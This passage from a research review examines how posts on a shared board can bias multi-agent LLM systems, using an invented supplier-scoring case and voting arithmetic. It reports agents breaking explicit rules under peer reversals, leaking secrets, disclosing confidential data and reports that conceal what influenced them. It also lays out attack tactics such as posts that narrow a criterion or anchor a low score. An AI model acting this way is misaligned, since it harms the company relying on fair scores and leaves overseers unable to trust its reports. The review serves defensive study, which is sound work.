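The agents also began to make rules for one another. Zhang counted 22 posts in which an agent told its peers what not to do, although the board's instructions didn't ask for this. In the exchange Zhang describes most fully, the rule was sound because it repeated a limit the system text had already set. But if agents regularly post rules unprompted, a hostile rule won't stand out by its form. Zhang planted no hostile posts in these runs and leaves that test to later work.

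Check Point, a security company, planted posts in an experiment. Laurmaa, one of the company's research engineers, describes it in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた* dates the experiment's publication to 12 October 2026. The idea for the experiment came from the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which one agent's message cited its peers' conduct as a reason to carry on.

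Check Point placed one agent in a finance team and told it not to open a certain folder. The agent had to write a report that required a file from that folder, so it could obey only by saying it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, the agent read a board with updates from ten teammates. Check Point scripted all the teammates' posts, which let it repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

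Some of the scripted posts argued for breaking the rule. In others, a teammate first posted that it agreed with the rule and would obey it, then later reported that it had reconsidered and opened the file. The teammate gave no reason and didn't ask the tested agent to do the same.

| Series | What the teammates posted | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and single reversal | No intervention | 33% |
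| | Insisted that the restriction had been lifted and that several of them had read the file | 11% |
| | Weighed the cost of delay against a brief look | 9% |
| | Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% |
| | One reversal | 48% |
| Main experiment | No reversals | 44% |
| | Four reversals | 74% |
| | Eight reversals | 98% |

Compared with the baseline in each series, arguments cut violations by roughly half or more, while reversals raised them steeply. The comparison has to be made within each series because the two had different starting rates.

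Direct pressure may have drawn the agent's attention to the rule. When a teammate argued from costs and benefits, the agent replied that the rule was "categorical". Laurmaa suggests that a reversal has the opposite effect because it seems to signal new information. Similarly, Ahn and Chang found that a false correction worked better when presented as a record of past success than when made directly by a colleague.

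Another explanation is that the agent had been using its teammates' agreement as evidence of what the rule was. In one run, it posted that all the agents had confirmed the restriction. Six of them then changed their minds, and it opened the folder on its next turn, perhaps because it could no longer use their agreement to support its reading of the rule.

Claimed permission may also have contributed. The agent gave no explanation in about 90 per cent of the violations that followed a reversal. When it did explain, it cited an unverified message saying the restriction had been lifted. Laurmaa describes the runs in the main experiment as identical apart from the number of reversals, so the message alone can't explain the rise from 44 to 98 per cent. But the reversals could have made the message more believable, and the published comparisons don't separate the two effects.

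In more than 400 violations after at least one reversal, the agent never named a teammate as a reason. If a biased score works the same way, the report behind it will not show that a post on the board influenced it.

Check Point has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a product that blocks forbidden actions by agents, and Laurmaa's article ends by recommending that product. The article calls the model a leading one but doesn't name it. @IT also cautions that a test of one model in one controlled scenario can't give a violation rate for agents in general. The gap between 44 and 98 per cent is far too wide to be chance over hundreds of runs, but nobody else has reported repeating the experiment.

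Other tests suggest that direct requests sometimes work. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* covers an AE Studio experiment in which coding agents had to repair a pricing service while guarding a secret token. A forum of 24 other agents offered the solution, but only to agents that handed over the token and ran a setup script. In 181 trials, the agents gave up the token in 15 per cent and ran the script in 24 per cent. On ordinary forums, the figures were 2 per cent and zero. GPT-6.1-Sol refused in all 50 of its trials, and cheaper models accounted for much of the leaking.

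The forum in that test had something the agents needed, whereas Check Point's teammates offered only arguments. Persistence can also matter. In another case on Bau Lab's site, an agent refused a person's demands more than a dozen times, then gave in under sustained emotional pressure.

Cues from several sources may reinforce one another. The Korean newspaper article *“승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (송, 2026) describes an experiment with six models and 3,360 tasks in 16 simulated workplaces. The researchers varied three pressures: a colleague agent that recommended skipping a safety step, a memory of past exceptions, and a boss's order to act now and get approval later. Agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5 per cent of tasks with none of these pressures, 60.1 per cent with two, and 50.3 per cent with all three. These totals don't isolate the colleague's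 effect, but they show that the risk does not rise steadily as pressures are added.

Researchers have also tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for companies, a role close to the supplier example. Compliance with regulations fell sharply in all twelve when the researchers added financial incentives, managers' demands, pressure from employees or information about how peers had fared.

### Why Zhang and Check Point got different results

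In Zhang's 104 runs where agents learned of a peer's edit, no agent edited the test. Check Point's agent broke its rule almost every time after eight teammates had done so. These results may not conflict, because the two experiments differ in many ways.

| | Zhang | Check Point |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Editing a test file | Opening a folder |
| Peer conduct | One agent's edit in the past | Up to eight of ten teammates changing sides during the task |
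| Where the agent learned of it | First user message | Shared board, read before each step |
| Models | Sol, Fable and Gemini | One unnamed leading model |
| Violations without peer influence | 0 of 46 runs | 33% or 44%, depending on the series |

The last row may matter most. Check Point adjusted its scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, which made any influence easy to see. Zhang's agents never broke the rule in the plain version, so a small influence could have gone unnoticed.

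The odds of an event are the probability *p* that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or *p* / (1 − *p*). In Check Point's test, a single reversal raised the rate from 33 to 48 per cent, which multiplied the odds by about 1.9. If one peer had the same effect on the odds for an agent that breaks a rule 1 per cent of the time, the rate would rise only to about 1.9 per cent, and a set of seven runs would usually contain no violations.

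Eight reversals multiplied the odds by roughly 60. For the same cautious agent, that would raise the rate from 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. This assumes that peers multiply the odds by the same amount whatever the starting point, which neither study tested. Still, the estimate shows why Zhang's result for one peer isn't enough to predict what a crowd could do.

Zhang's strict instructions also warned the agents not to treat a peer's conduct as permission, which probably helped. But the warning can't be the whole explanation, because the benchmark's instructions didn't include one and the agent still made no edits in 30 runs with a peer. The benchmark's instructions did tell the agent to stop when it found a faulty test, which gave it an easy alternative to making an edit.

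The results on claimed permission also seem to differ. Zhang's forged message moved Sol towards the forbidden act, while Check Point's agent became more careful when its teammates insisted that the restriction had been lifted. The supposed source of the permission probably explains the difference, since a human in charge can lift a restriction but a teammate normally can't. If so, a false report of a manager's decision would be more dangerous on a board than a colleague's opinion, although neither experiment compared the two directly.

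Both experiments measured whether an agent would do something that its instructions plainly forbade. In the supplier example, no instruction forbids the agents from giving Bidder B two more points. Zhang's figures in particular may therefore understate how easily agents can be biased, since the models refused mainly because of an explicit rule.

### A newer or more detailed version of the rule

A post can also succeed by looking like part of the rules an agent is already trying to follow. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in data agents, which answer business questions by querying databases, running code and writing reports. It covers four open-source systems and two commercial ones, Databricks Genie and BigQuery.

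One of the eight weaknesses it identifies is "implicit trust bias", in which an agent picks one of two conflicting items in a company's data even though the system has no rule for which takes precedence. In a policy-conflict attack, the attacker adds a conflicting item and relies on the agent to prefer it.

In the study's example, an agent receives a request for total revenue. A comment on the revenue column contains an instruction to use the amounts as stored, but an attacker has planted a file with an instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5. The agent follows the file and reports a figure 50 per cent too high.

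The attacker in this example needs very little access. The study assumes that the attacker can't change the model, the software, the database system or the security policies. An outside data supplier plants the file, and an honest employee later triggers the attack by asking an ordinary question. As with a biased bid score, permission checks would not catch the result.

The same study lists a related weakness in data agents, which don't verify that content is authentic before they use it. In the revenue example, knowing who had written the file would have helped the agent choose between the two definitions. Without that information, the agent had to judge them by their content and appearance. Provenance checks on a notice board would help agents in the same way.

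Two everyday conventions probably lead agents to favour a posted rule in that situation. A later instruction normally replaces an earlier one, as when a user corrects a request mid-conversation. A specific instruction normally fills in the details of a general one, as when a manual explains how to apply a company policy. A post written during the task is newer than the criteria the agents received at the start, and it can easily be more detailed. The revenue example doesn't separate these two effects, and a proper test would vary a rule's age and detail independently.

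On a notice board, a planted rule that adds detail to an existing one may be harder to catch than a rule that contradicts it. The planted revenue file contradicts the column comment, so a careful agent could notice the conflict and ask someone. A post that spells out how to award the 15 points for quality of support contradicts nothing, but it can narrow the criterion so that only Bidder B meets it, while appearing to help everyone score consistently.

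A rule can also change after agents have accepted it. In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent obeyed a "constitution", a document of rules that an outsider could edit, and shared it with other agents. The outsider could therefore reach those agents without dealing with them directly, since they received the document from a peer.

The design of these agents made them especially open to such a document. They ran on OpenClaw, a framework that keeps an agent's personality, operating instructions and long-term memory in text files. OpenClaw loads the main instruction files into the context window on every turn, and the agent can edit all of them. An agent that accepts an outsider's rule can therefore write it into the same files as its owner's instructions, where the rule's position no longer shows who wrote it.

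Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, not to measure how often they happen, so the case shows only that this can occur. The study also lists attacks that failed, including a prompt injection broadcast to the agents, which they recognised as a policy violation. A constitution is harder to recognise as an attack because a group of agents can reasonably want common rules.

A notice board could carry the same risk if a post linked to a scoring guide stored elsewhere. The agents might check the guide when the link first appeared and find nothing wrong. If they later reopened the link without checking the guide again, they would apply any changes its editor had made since, even though the post itself had not changed.

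## How a post changes the reports that readers write

In the supplier example, a post can change the scores and reasons in a reader's report even if the reader never adopts it as a rule. It may lead the reader to find different evidence, give some criteria more weight, or describe the same bid in a warmer or colder tone. None of these changes breaks an instruction, and each can look like ordinary judgement.

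### Measuring the shift

The shift is an agent's judgement with the injected content minus its judgement on the same case without it:

shift = *S*<sub>with</sub> − *S*<sub>without</sub>

Each *S* is a bid's average score over repeated runs. The model, the bid, the criteria and the rest of the board stay the same.

Suppose a reader scores Bidder B five times without the hostile post and gives it 72, 73, 74, 75 and 76 points, an average of 74. With the post on the board, it gives 74, 75, 76, 77 and 78, an average of 76. That two-point rise is enough for Bidder B to win the invented contest described earlier. But five runs of each kind are too few to be sure that the post raised the score, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to just above four points. With the same spread, twenty runs of each kind would narrow the interval to about one to three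 points.

The experimenter also needs the shift for Bidder A. If the post raised both bids by two points, the ranking would stay the same.

A model may change its answer simply because it is answering again, so the hostile content may not cause all of a shift. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) controlled for this by having agents answer a question, then answer it again with nothing new, with other answers as plain text, or with those answers attributed to six named people. Across four open-weight models, wrong peers misled the agents much more than correct peers helped them. A notice-board test could use a harmless post of similar length as its control.

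### Which evidence the reader finds

An agent that searches for evidence can go wrong before it reads any. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models in small fictional worlds, each with a question and 19 to 29 short documents, which the models searched with a limited number of tool calls. In one test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, but the documents stayed the same, so the agent could still find the evidence against that answer.

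The table shows, in percentage points, how much the suggestion reduced both accuracy and the share of runs in which a search returned any document against the wrong answer. A negative figure is an improvement.

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in finding counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
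| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The two GPT-5.6 models often didn't see the counter-evidence, because the user's suggestion changed what they searched for. GLM-5 and Haiku found it as often as they did without the suggestion but still gave more wrong answers, so their errors arose later, when they chose what to open or decided what to believe. The three larger Claude models were hardly affected. A user's suggestion carries more authority than a colleague's post, so these results may overstate a post's effect.

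Putting a document that supported a wrong answer first in the search results also made all the models adopt that answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points, although missing responses make the result for Claude Fable 5 unreliable. Opus 5 was never wrong in the 58 trials where it opened the document with the right answer, but it adopted the wrong answer in 43 per cent of the 142 trials where it didn't open that document. Sol opened the right document in 193 of 200 trials and still adopted the wrong answer in 69 per cent of them. When Xiao and Yu supplied all the evidence in full, the order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models. A post may therefore influence readers more when they must choose which supporting documents to open than when they receive every document in full.

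Records of past work can also make a reader less likely to change course. Xiao and Yu gave some agents a history of ten unproductive search steps and others a neutral history of the same length. The unproductive history reduced the rate of switching to a better line of search by 63.5 percentage points for Qwen3-Next and by 15 points for Opus 5, but did not affect MiniMax. Describing the work as someone else's made no detectable difference. A colleague's long record of pursuing the wrong question, posted on a notice board, could therefore discourage a reader from changing course as much as the reader's own history would.

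### How the reader weighs what it finds

A reader with all the right evidence still has to decide how much each fact matters. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) describes experiments in which agents ranked seven items, such as rental listings, after reading a short background text that linked an invented concept to harm. The text changed how often the agents put a target item in their top two, even though it contained no instructions on what to choose. When the text came before the items in the user's message, it had this effect on almost every model and in almost every domain. Placing it after the items weakened the effect for most models in at least one domain.

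Readers read the notice board before they start work, so a post is in the more effective position. A post that linked one of Bidder A's components to accidents could lead readers to mark down Bidder A's bid under an existing safety criterion. The post wouldn't change the criterion or contain a scoring rule that a filter could detect. However, the experiments treated the effect of text in the user's message as an upper limit, so a colleague's post would probably have a smaller effect.

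A posted score can have a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they added a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score. They chose the score at random from below 4, the acceptance threshold, so it held no information about the text.

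Ratings fell in seven of the eight models. The average fall was 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which would be about 14 and 8 points on the company's 100-point scale. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. For Claude, the share of ratings at or above the threshold dropped by 22 percentage points. In a few cases examined more closely, the presence of the note mattered more than the number in it. Because the note had several parts, the score's separate effect is unknown. Even so, these shifts are far larger than the two points Bidder B needed, so a compromised agent might do better to post a low provisional score for Bidder A than to invent a rule.

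### Tone without a number

A run of negative remarks can make a later judgement more negative, even if the remarks contain no number or rule. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked twelve models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. The models answered each question either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 exchanges in which 90 per cent of the answers had been "yes" or 90 per cent had been "no". On average, the history moved the answers about five percentage points towards its majority answer. Negative histories had about one and a half times the effect of positive ones, and five exchanges had as much effect as fifty.

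A model's answers shifted about twice as much on items it was unsure about in a fresh conversation as on items it always answered the same way, so close bids would be the easiest to sway. However, Temkit excluded about 7 per cent of the responses because the software couldn't classify them, and under the least favourable assumption about them the effect nearly disappears. The histories also consisted of the model's own answers, not a colleague's. In Han and Zhang's blackboard, where agents have no private memories, an agent's own answers and its colleagues' answers would appear on the same board.

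### Ten comments in a chain of agents

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) measured how a shift passes from one agent's report to the next. The agents judged whether 32 officials, 31 legislators and one mayor, should be removed from office in Taiwan's 2025 recall votes. They ran on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose training data ended before the votes.

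Three agents worked in a chain. All received the same official evidence, made up of Wikipedia background and 7,108 posts from the officials' Facebook pages. Each agent gave a stance from −3 (strongly against the recall) to +3 (strongly for it), a confidence figure and a short reason, and the next agent received all three. Hsu and colleagues rescaled the stance to run from −1 to +1, so one step on the original scale equals about 0.33. They tested nine chains, six with the three models in each possible order and three with one model throughout.

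The injected content was ten real comments from the social network Threads, eight of which favoured the recall. In one condition no agent saw the comments, in another only the first agent did, and in a third all three did. The shift was an agent's stance with the comments minus the stance without them, for the same agent position, case and combination of models. Recall votes have no agreed right answer, so the experiment measured how much the comments changed the agents' stances, not whether they made the agents less accurate.

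The results for the first agent depended heavily on the model.

| First agent | Stance without comments | Stance with comments | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.11 | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.36 | −0.19 | +0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| All three | −0.18 | −0.01 | +0.17 |

The comments changed Claude's average verdict from opposition to support, while Gemini's shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The average shift was +0.171, about half a step on the seven-point scale.

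When only the first agent saw the comments, the shift fell from +0.171 at that agent to +0.105 at the second and +0.078 at the third, a total drop of 54 per cent. When every agent saw them, the shift at the second and third agents was 0.032 higher on average, at roughly +0.12. This was still below the first agent's shift, so seeing the comments again slowed the decline but did not stop it.

The condition in which every agent saw the comments most resembles a notice board, where a hostile post stays visible to all readers. The results suggest that a board preserves more of a shift than a chain of handoffs does. But the difference was modest, and each agent also saw its predecessor's verdict, which readers on some boards would not see.

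A mirrored set of comments against the recall moved the agents the other way, by −0.066, −0.058 and −0.047. The first shift could be due to chance, but the combined effect on the second and third agents was statistically significant. Hsu and colleagues assembled the two sets of comments differently, so the sizes of their effects don't show whether agents are easier to push in one direction.

More comments did not produce a larger shift. Raising the number from ten to fifty reduced the shift by 0.076, and the effect of a hundred comments did not clearly differ from that of ten. Ten comments with an extreme tone produced a shift of +0.205, compared with +0.104 for ten mild ones. This suggests that one strongly worded post could have more effect than many mild ones, as does Temkit's finding that five exchanges had as much effect as fifty.

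### What the reason carries

The second agent never saw the comments, so they could influence it only through the stance, confidence and reason in the first agent's message. Hsu and colleagues repeated the runs with parts of that message missing. They had no matched chains without comments for these versions, so they measured drift, which is an agent's stance minus the stance the same model takes when given only the official evidence.

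| What the next agent received | Average drift at the second and third agents |
|---|---|
| Stance, confidence and reason | +0.097 |
| Stance and confidence only | +0.021 |
| Reason only | +0.067 |

Removing the reason eliminated nearly four-fifths of the drift, and keeping only the reason left about two-thirds of it. This suggests that free prose on a notice board influences readers more than a bare rating does. But a reason can state a conclusion in words ("the case for removal is strong"), so the test doesn't show whether the arguments, the tone or the conclusion caused the drift.

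Kapetanovic and colleagues, by contrast, found that a note containing little more than a score lowered ratings, but the two situations differed. The agents in the recall chains had a large body of evidence and were told to use the earlier judgement only for reference and form their own. The note in the scoring experiment looked like an official record of an earlier evaluation. A provisional score on a board could resemble either, depending on how the system presents it.

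Agents in the chains corrected some of what they inherited. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the receiving model inherited a stance that differed from the one it took from the evidence alone. It changed the inherited stance in 42 per cent of those cases, and on average moved about a quarter of the way back to its own reading. It made larger corrections when the gap was wider. Hsu and colleagues call this re-anchoring, though they infer it from the agents' outputs and can't identify what happens inside the models.

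Receivers kept the inherited stance in 76 per cent of these cases when the sender was the same model and in 53 per cent when it was a different one. Yet mixed-model chains did not reduce the injected shift significantly more than single-model chains. The average shift over the second and third agents was +0.079 in mixed chains and +0.116 in single-model chains, and the uncertainty is large enough that mixing models could still have a moderate benefit. The order of the models made no detectable difference either.

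An agent needs its own evidence to re-anchor. Every agent in the recall study had the full official file, but each agent in the supplier example reads only some of the documents. An agent with little evidence about Bidder B would have less to re-anchor on, so the shift could fade more slowly.

The study ran each condition once, on one political topic in one language, with models from 2025. The injected comments carried a label identifying them as social media, a warning sign that a colleague's post would lack. Hsu and colleagues also kept the comments fixed, whereas a real attacker could keep rewriting a post until it influenced the next reader despite that reader's review.

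### Why the reasons look clean

An auditor might look for the attack by searching the agents' reasons for claims taken from the comments. Hsu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 do this without telling it each agent's stance or condition, and required it to quote the words that repeated a claim. Only 4.9 per cent of the reasons repeated one, and the agents that repeated no claims still shifted by +0.147.

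The reasons became more negative in tone. Their average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to +1, fell from −0.032 to −0.128, and it fell in 28 of the 32 cases. The reasons' length and certainty didn't change detectably. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the comments worked through tone rather than argument.

That conclusion goes slightly further than the check supports. GPT-4.1 was instructed not to count any point that an agent could have drawn from the official evidence. If a hostile comment led an agent to pick a damaging but genuine fact from a Facebook page, the check would find no borrowed claim. The agents may therefore have changed which evidence they selected as well as their tone. In either case, an auditor who reads only the reason sees a plausible argument from legitimate sources.

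Some models write out private reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can reveal more than their reports do. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged a hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning traces but in none of its answers. For Step-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were about 98 per cent in the traces and 3 to 5 per cent in the answers. An auditor who sees only these agents' reports would miss nearly every acknowledgement.

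Other reasoning traces contain no sign of the influence. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models label fixed responses as safe or unsafe, and sometimes told them what the verdict would mean for the model that had written the responses. When told that high scores would lead to that model's release to millions of users, a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 labelled 23.3 per cent of a set of subtly harmful responses unsafe, down from 33.1 per cent. A keyword search of its 4,560 reasoning traces found no acknowledgement of these consequences. The search could have missed unexpected wording, and a model may be less likely to mention a sentence about consequences than a hint that gives the answer.

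*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation isn't necessarily false because it leaves out an influence, such as a hint. If a post draws a reader's attention to certain facts, the reader may give an honest and accurate account of how it reasoned from them but omit why those facts came to mind.

A changed finding can also make a biased verdict look consistent. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which tested automated résumé screening, describes a case where a user inside the company asked the system to override a rejection. The system moved the candidate to the shortlist and also changed its finding on a requirement it had marked as not met, although the résumé had not changed. An auditor checking whether the verdict matched the stated findings would have seen no problem. An open request like this one at least leaves a trace that a subtle post would not.

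An experimenter can measure changes in the explanation separately from changes in the score. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had models compare pairs of summaries, with and without misleading labels about where each summary came from. For pairs where the verdict stayed the same, they converted the two explanations *x* and *y* into vectors that represent their meaning and calculated the distance between them:

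δ(*x*, *y*) = (1 − cos(*x*, *y*)) / 2

The distance is zero if the vectors point the same way and one if they point in opposite directions. Tapwal and colleagues found that labels changed both rankings and explanations. In the supplier example, the same measure could show that a post had changed how a reader justified a score of 74, even if the score did not change. This measure would need a baseline too, since a model rarely words its explanation the same way twice.

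### Steering with a choice of posts

Every test described so far added something to what the agent read. An attacker may also be able to steer readers by controlling which ordinary posts they see. Usman (2026), in *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults*, tested this with simulated social media feeds and four small open models. The first version of the study, from June 2026, came with records of 2,785 runs.

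In each run, an agent read five short posts per turn for ten turns and chose to like, share or skip each one. It then answered a question with three options, such as whether a chief executive should require office work, allow a mix or let staff work remotely. No post contained an instruction. For the main comparison, each model did 20 runs with random posts and 20 with posts that all argued for a return to the office.

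| Model | Recommended remote work after random posts | After one-sided posts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Gemma 4-e4b | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen 3.5-2B | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Llama mostly switched to the mixed option. Another set of runs varied how many of the five posts in each turn were one-sided. Llama still recommended remote work in every run with one such post, in 90 per cent of runs with two or three, and in 65 per cent with five. The main comparison gave 50 per cent rather than 65, which shows how much results from 20 runs can vary. On other questions, one-sided posts raised Llama's support for looser access controls from 15 to 100 per cent, but never led it to adopt a risky outside software package.

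Usman first attributed the pattern to the models' default opinions, arguing that a feed could sway an uncertain model but not reverse a firm view or strengthen one the model already held. A revision in October 2026 withdrew that claim. It also added better-matched comparisons, which were needed because the first version drew its one-sided and random posts from different collections. In the revised results, selecting one-sided posts still moved Llama, but changing only the order of posts did not, and Gemma no longer moved. The June figures for Gemma therefore shouldn't count as evidence of a general effect.

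The result on order fits Xiao and Yu's findings. Usman's agents received every post in full, much like the agents in Xiao and Yu's test that had all the evidence from the start. In that test, order had a strong effect on the agents that had to choose what to open. When agents read the whole notice board, an attacker may therefore gain more influence by deciding which posts stay up than by deciding which comes first. Han and Zhang's cleaner makes this kind of decision when it removes posts it classifies as useless.

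An attacker who posts one-sided messages on a board may not need many accounts. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) compared one hostile source with several in a simulated feed, keeping the number of times agents saw hostile posts the same. Using several sources did not reliably shift the agents' stance more than using one. In Check Point's experiment, the number of teammates who changed sides rose together with the number of posts about it, so repetition may explain part of the apparent peer pressure.

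Newer models may be harder to steer by selection. The October revision tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on six workplace decisions and found no statistically significant effect in any of the 18 comparisons. However, on one question about performance, Sol and Luna each differed by 40 percentage points between conditions. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with gaps of that size, a larger experiment might find an effect.

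## How biased reports become the final decision

Even if a post shifts every reader's report, it may not change the winner. The outcome also depends on the decider, which turns the reports into one decision. Deciders usually take a vote, average the scores or ask another model to judge the reports. Each method can withstand one reviewer's mistake, but only if most of the others don't make it too.

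### Votes, averages and judges

In a majority vote, each agent names one option, and an option wins if more than half name it. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes several variants, including cumulative voting, in which each agent spreads up to 25 points over the possible answers. It also describes a judge protocol, in which a new, neutral agent writes a final answer based on the reasoning in the others' answers. The supplier example has so far averaged the agents' scores.

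These methods use different parts of a report. A vote uses only the choice, so a two-point rise for Bidder B has no effect unless it changes which bid a reader puts first. An average uses the scores, so even a fraction of a point changes it. A judge also reads the reasons, and in Hsu and colleagues' chains of agents, most of the drift from one agent to the next came through the written reason.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

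Suppose the company's five agents vote for Bidder A or Bidder B, and Bidder A's bid is better on the company's criteria. The numbers in this example are invented. Each agent wrongly votes for Bidder B 20 per cent of the time. The agents err independently, so one agent's mistake on a case doesn't make another agent more likely to err on it.

If *n* agents each err with probability *p*, the chance that at least *m* of them err is a binomial sum:

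P(at least *m* wrong) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>, for *k* from *m* to *n*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of *n*. With five honest agents, Bidder B needs three wrong votes to win. If one of the five is compromised and always votes for Bidder B, two wrong votes from the other four are enough.

| Situation | Sum | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
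| Five honest agents, each wrong 20% of the time | 10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ | 5.8% |
| One agent always wrong, four wrong 20% of the time | 6(0.2)²(0.8)² + 4(0.2)³(0.8) + (0.2)⁴ | 18.1% |
| One agent always wrong, and its post makes the other four wrong 50% of the time | (6 + 4 + 1)(0.5)⁴ | 68.8% |

The compromised agent's own vote raises the error rate by about 12 percentage points, and its post adds about 51 more. Each of the other agents has to err only about 39 per cent of the time for the majority to be wrong in half of all cases.

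Removing the compromised agent from the vote would therefore solve only part of the problem. If the company removed the agent after the others had read its post, and broke ties with a coin toss, the four remaining agents would still choose Bidder B half the time. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) describes a defence that drops agents it has identified as malicious from the final vote and separately corrects the messages that agents exchange beforehand.

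The last row of the table still assumes that the four readers err independently after seeing the post. They might instead all adopt the rule and vote for Bidder B, or all ignore it and each err 20 per cent of the time, as before. For each reader to be wrong half the time overall, they would have to adopt the rule in 37.5 per cent of cases, and the majority would then be wrong 48.8 per cent of the time. The exact figure depends on how the readers' errors are related, but under both assumptions the post does more damage than the compromised agent's vote.

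### Models share errors without an attacker

The case for voting rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. When voters choose between two options, and each is right more often than not and errs independently, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) warns that correlated errors can erode or even reverse this advantage.

Language models meet the independence condition poorly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of items in the main dataset. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent,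 the expected number would have been fewer than one.

Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of votes, where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. The best single model matched or beat the panel on the other datasets too, and more sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy.

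The same problem appears in a task closer to applying a company's criteria. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model chose the right answer.

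Adding more reviewers can't fix this. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model each agent's judgement as a mixture of a factor common to all agents and an element of its own. For agents that are right with probability *p* > ½, the error of an unlimited majority settles at

ε = Φ(−Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) / √ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' underlying judgements, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Li and Hai estimated an average ρ of about 0.6 between open-weight models of different families, based on 174,384 votes by 28 models. If agents are right 80 per cent of the time and ρ is 0.6, the formula gives an error of about 14 per cent for an unlimited number of voters. The 5.8 per cent in the supplier example is therefore too low for a panel of real models. Repeated samples from one model were nearly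 identical, and a vote among three of them gave almost no gain.

A hostile post works like a common factor that the attacker controls, so it can make the agents' errors coincide. A successful post also raises each agent's own error rate, which ordinary correlation does not do, and directs the errors towards one bidder.

Agents that read their colleagues' assessments before voting can also come to share errors that are hard to see in any one vote. *POIROT* (2026) describes an experiment with no attacker, in which the agents of a failed system voted on which component had caused the failure. Each agent could name several components. After reading a summary of their peers' suspicions, many kept their own suspect and added the one that colleagues had flagged most often. On one system, 82 per cent of GPT-OSS 120B's votes and 36 per cent of DeepSeek's named both the faulty component and one that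 wasn't faulty, and the wrongly added components decided the result.

### What an average lets through

Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not a bias that all the agents share. If every agent adds two points to Bidder B's score, the average rises by two points, however many agents there are.

Even accidental overlap limits what an average can do. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance for *N* agents that are each right with probability *p* and whose correctness has an average correlation of ρ:

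Var = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*

As *N* grows, the variance falls toward *p*(1 − *p*)ρ but not below it. At a correlation of only 0.2, the result from an unlimited number of agents would vary as much as the result from five independent ones.

A single extreme score can also distort an average. In the invented contest described earlier, the compromised agent raised only Bidder B's score, to 100, and Bidder A still won by 80 to 79.2. If the compromised agent also cut Bidder A's score to 75, Bidder B would win by 79.2 to 79, even if the agent posted nothing on the notice board. But that agent would stand out, because it would put Bidder B 25 points ahead while all the other agents put Bidder A six points ahead.

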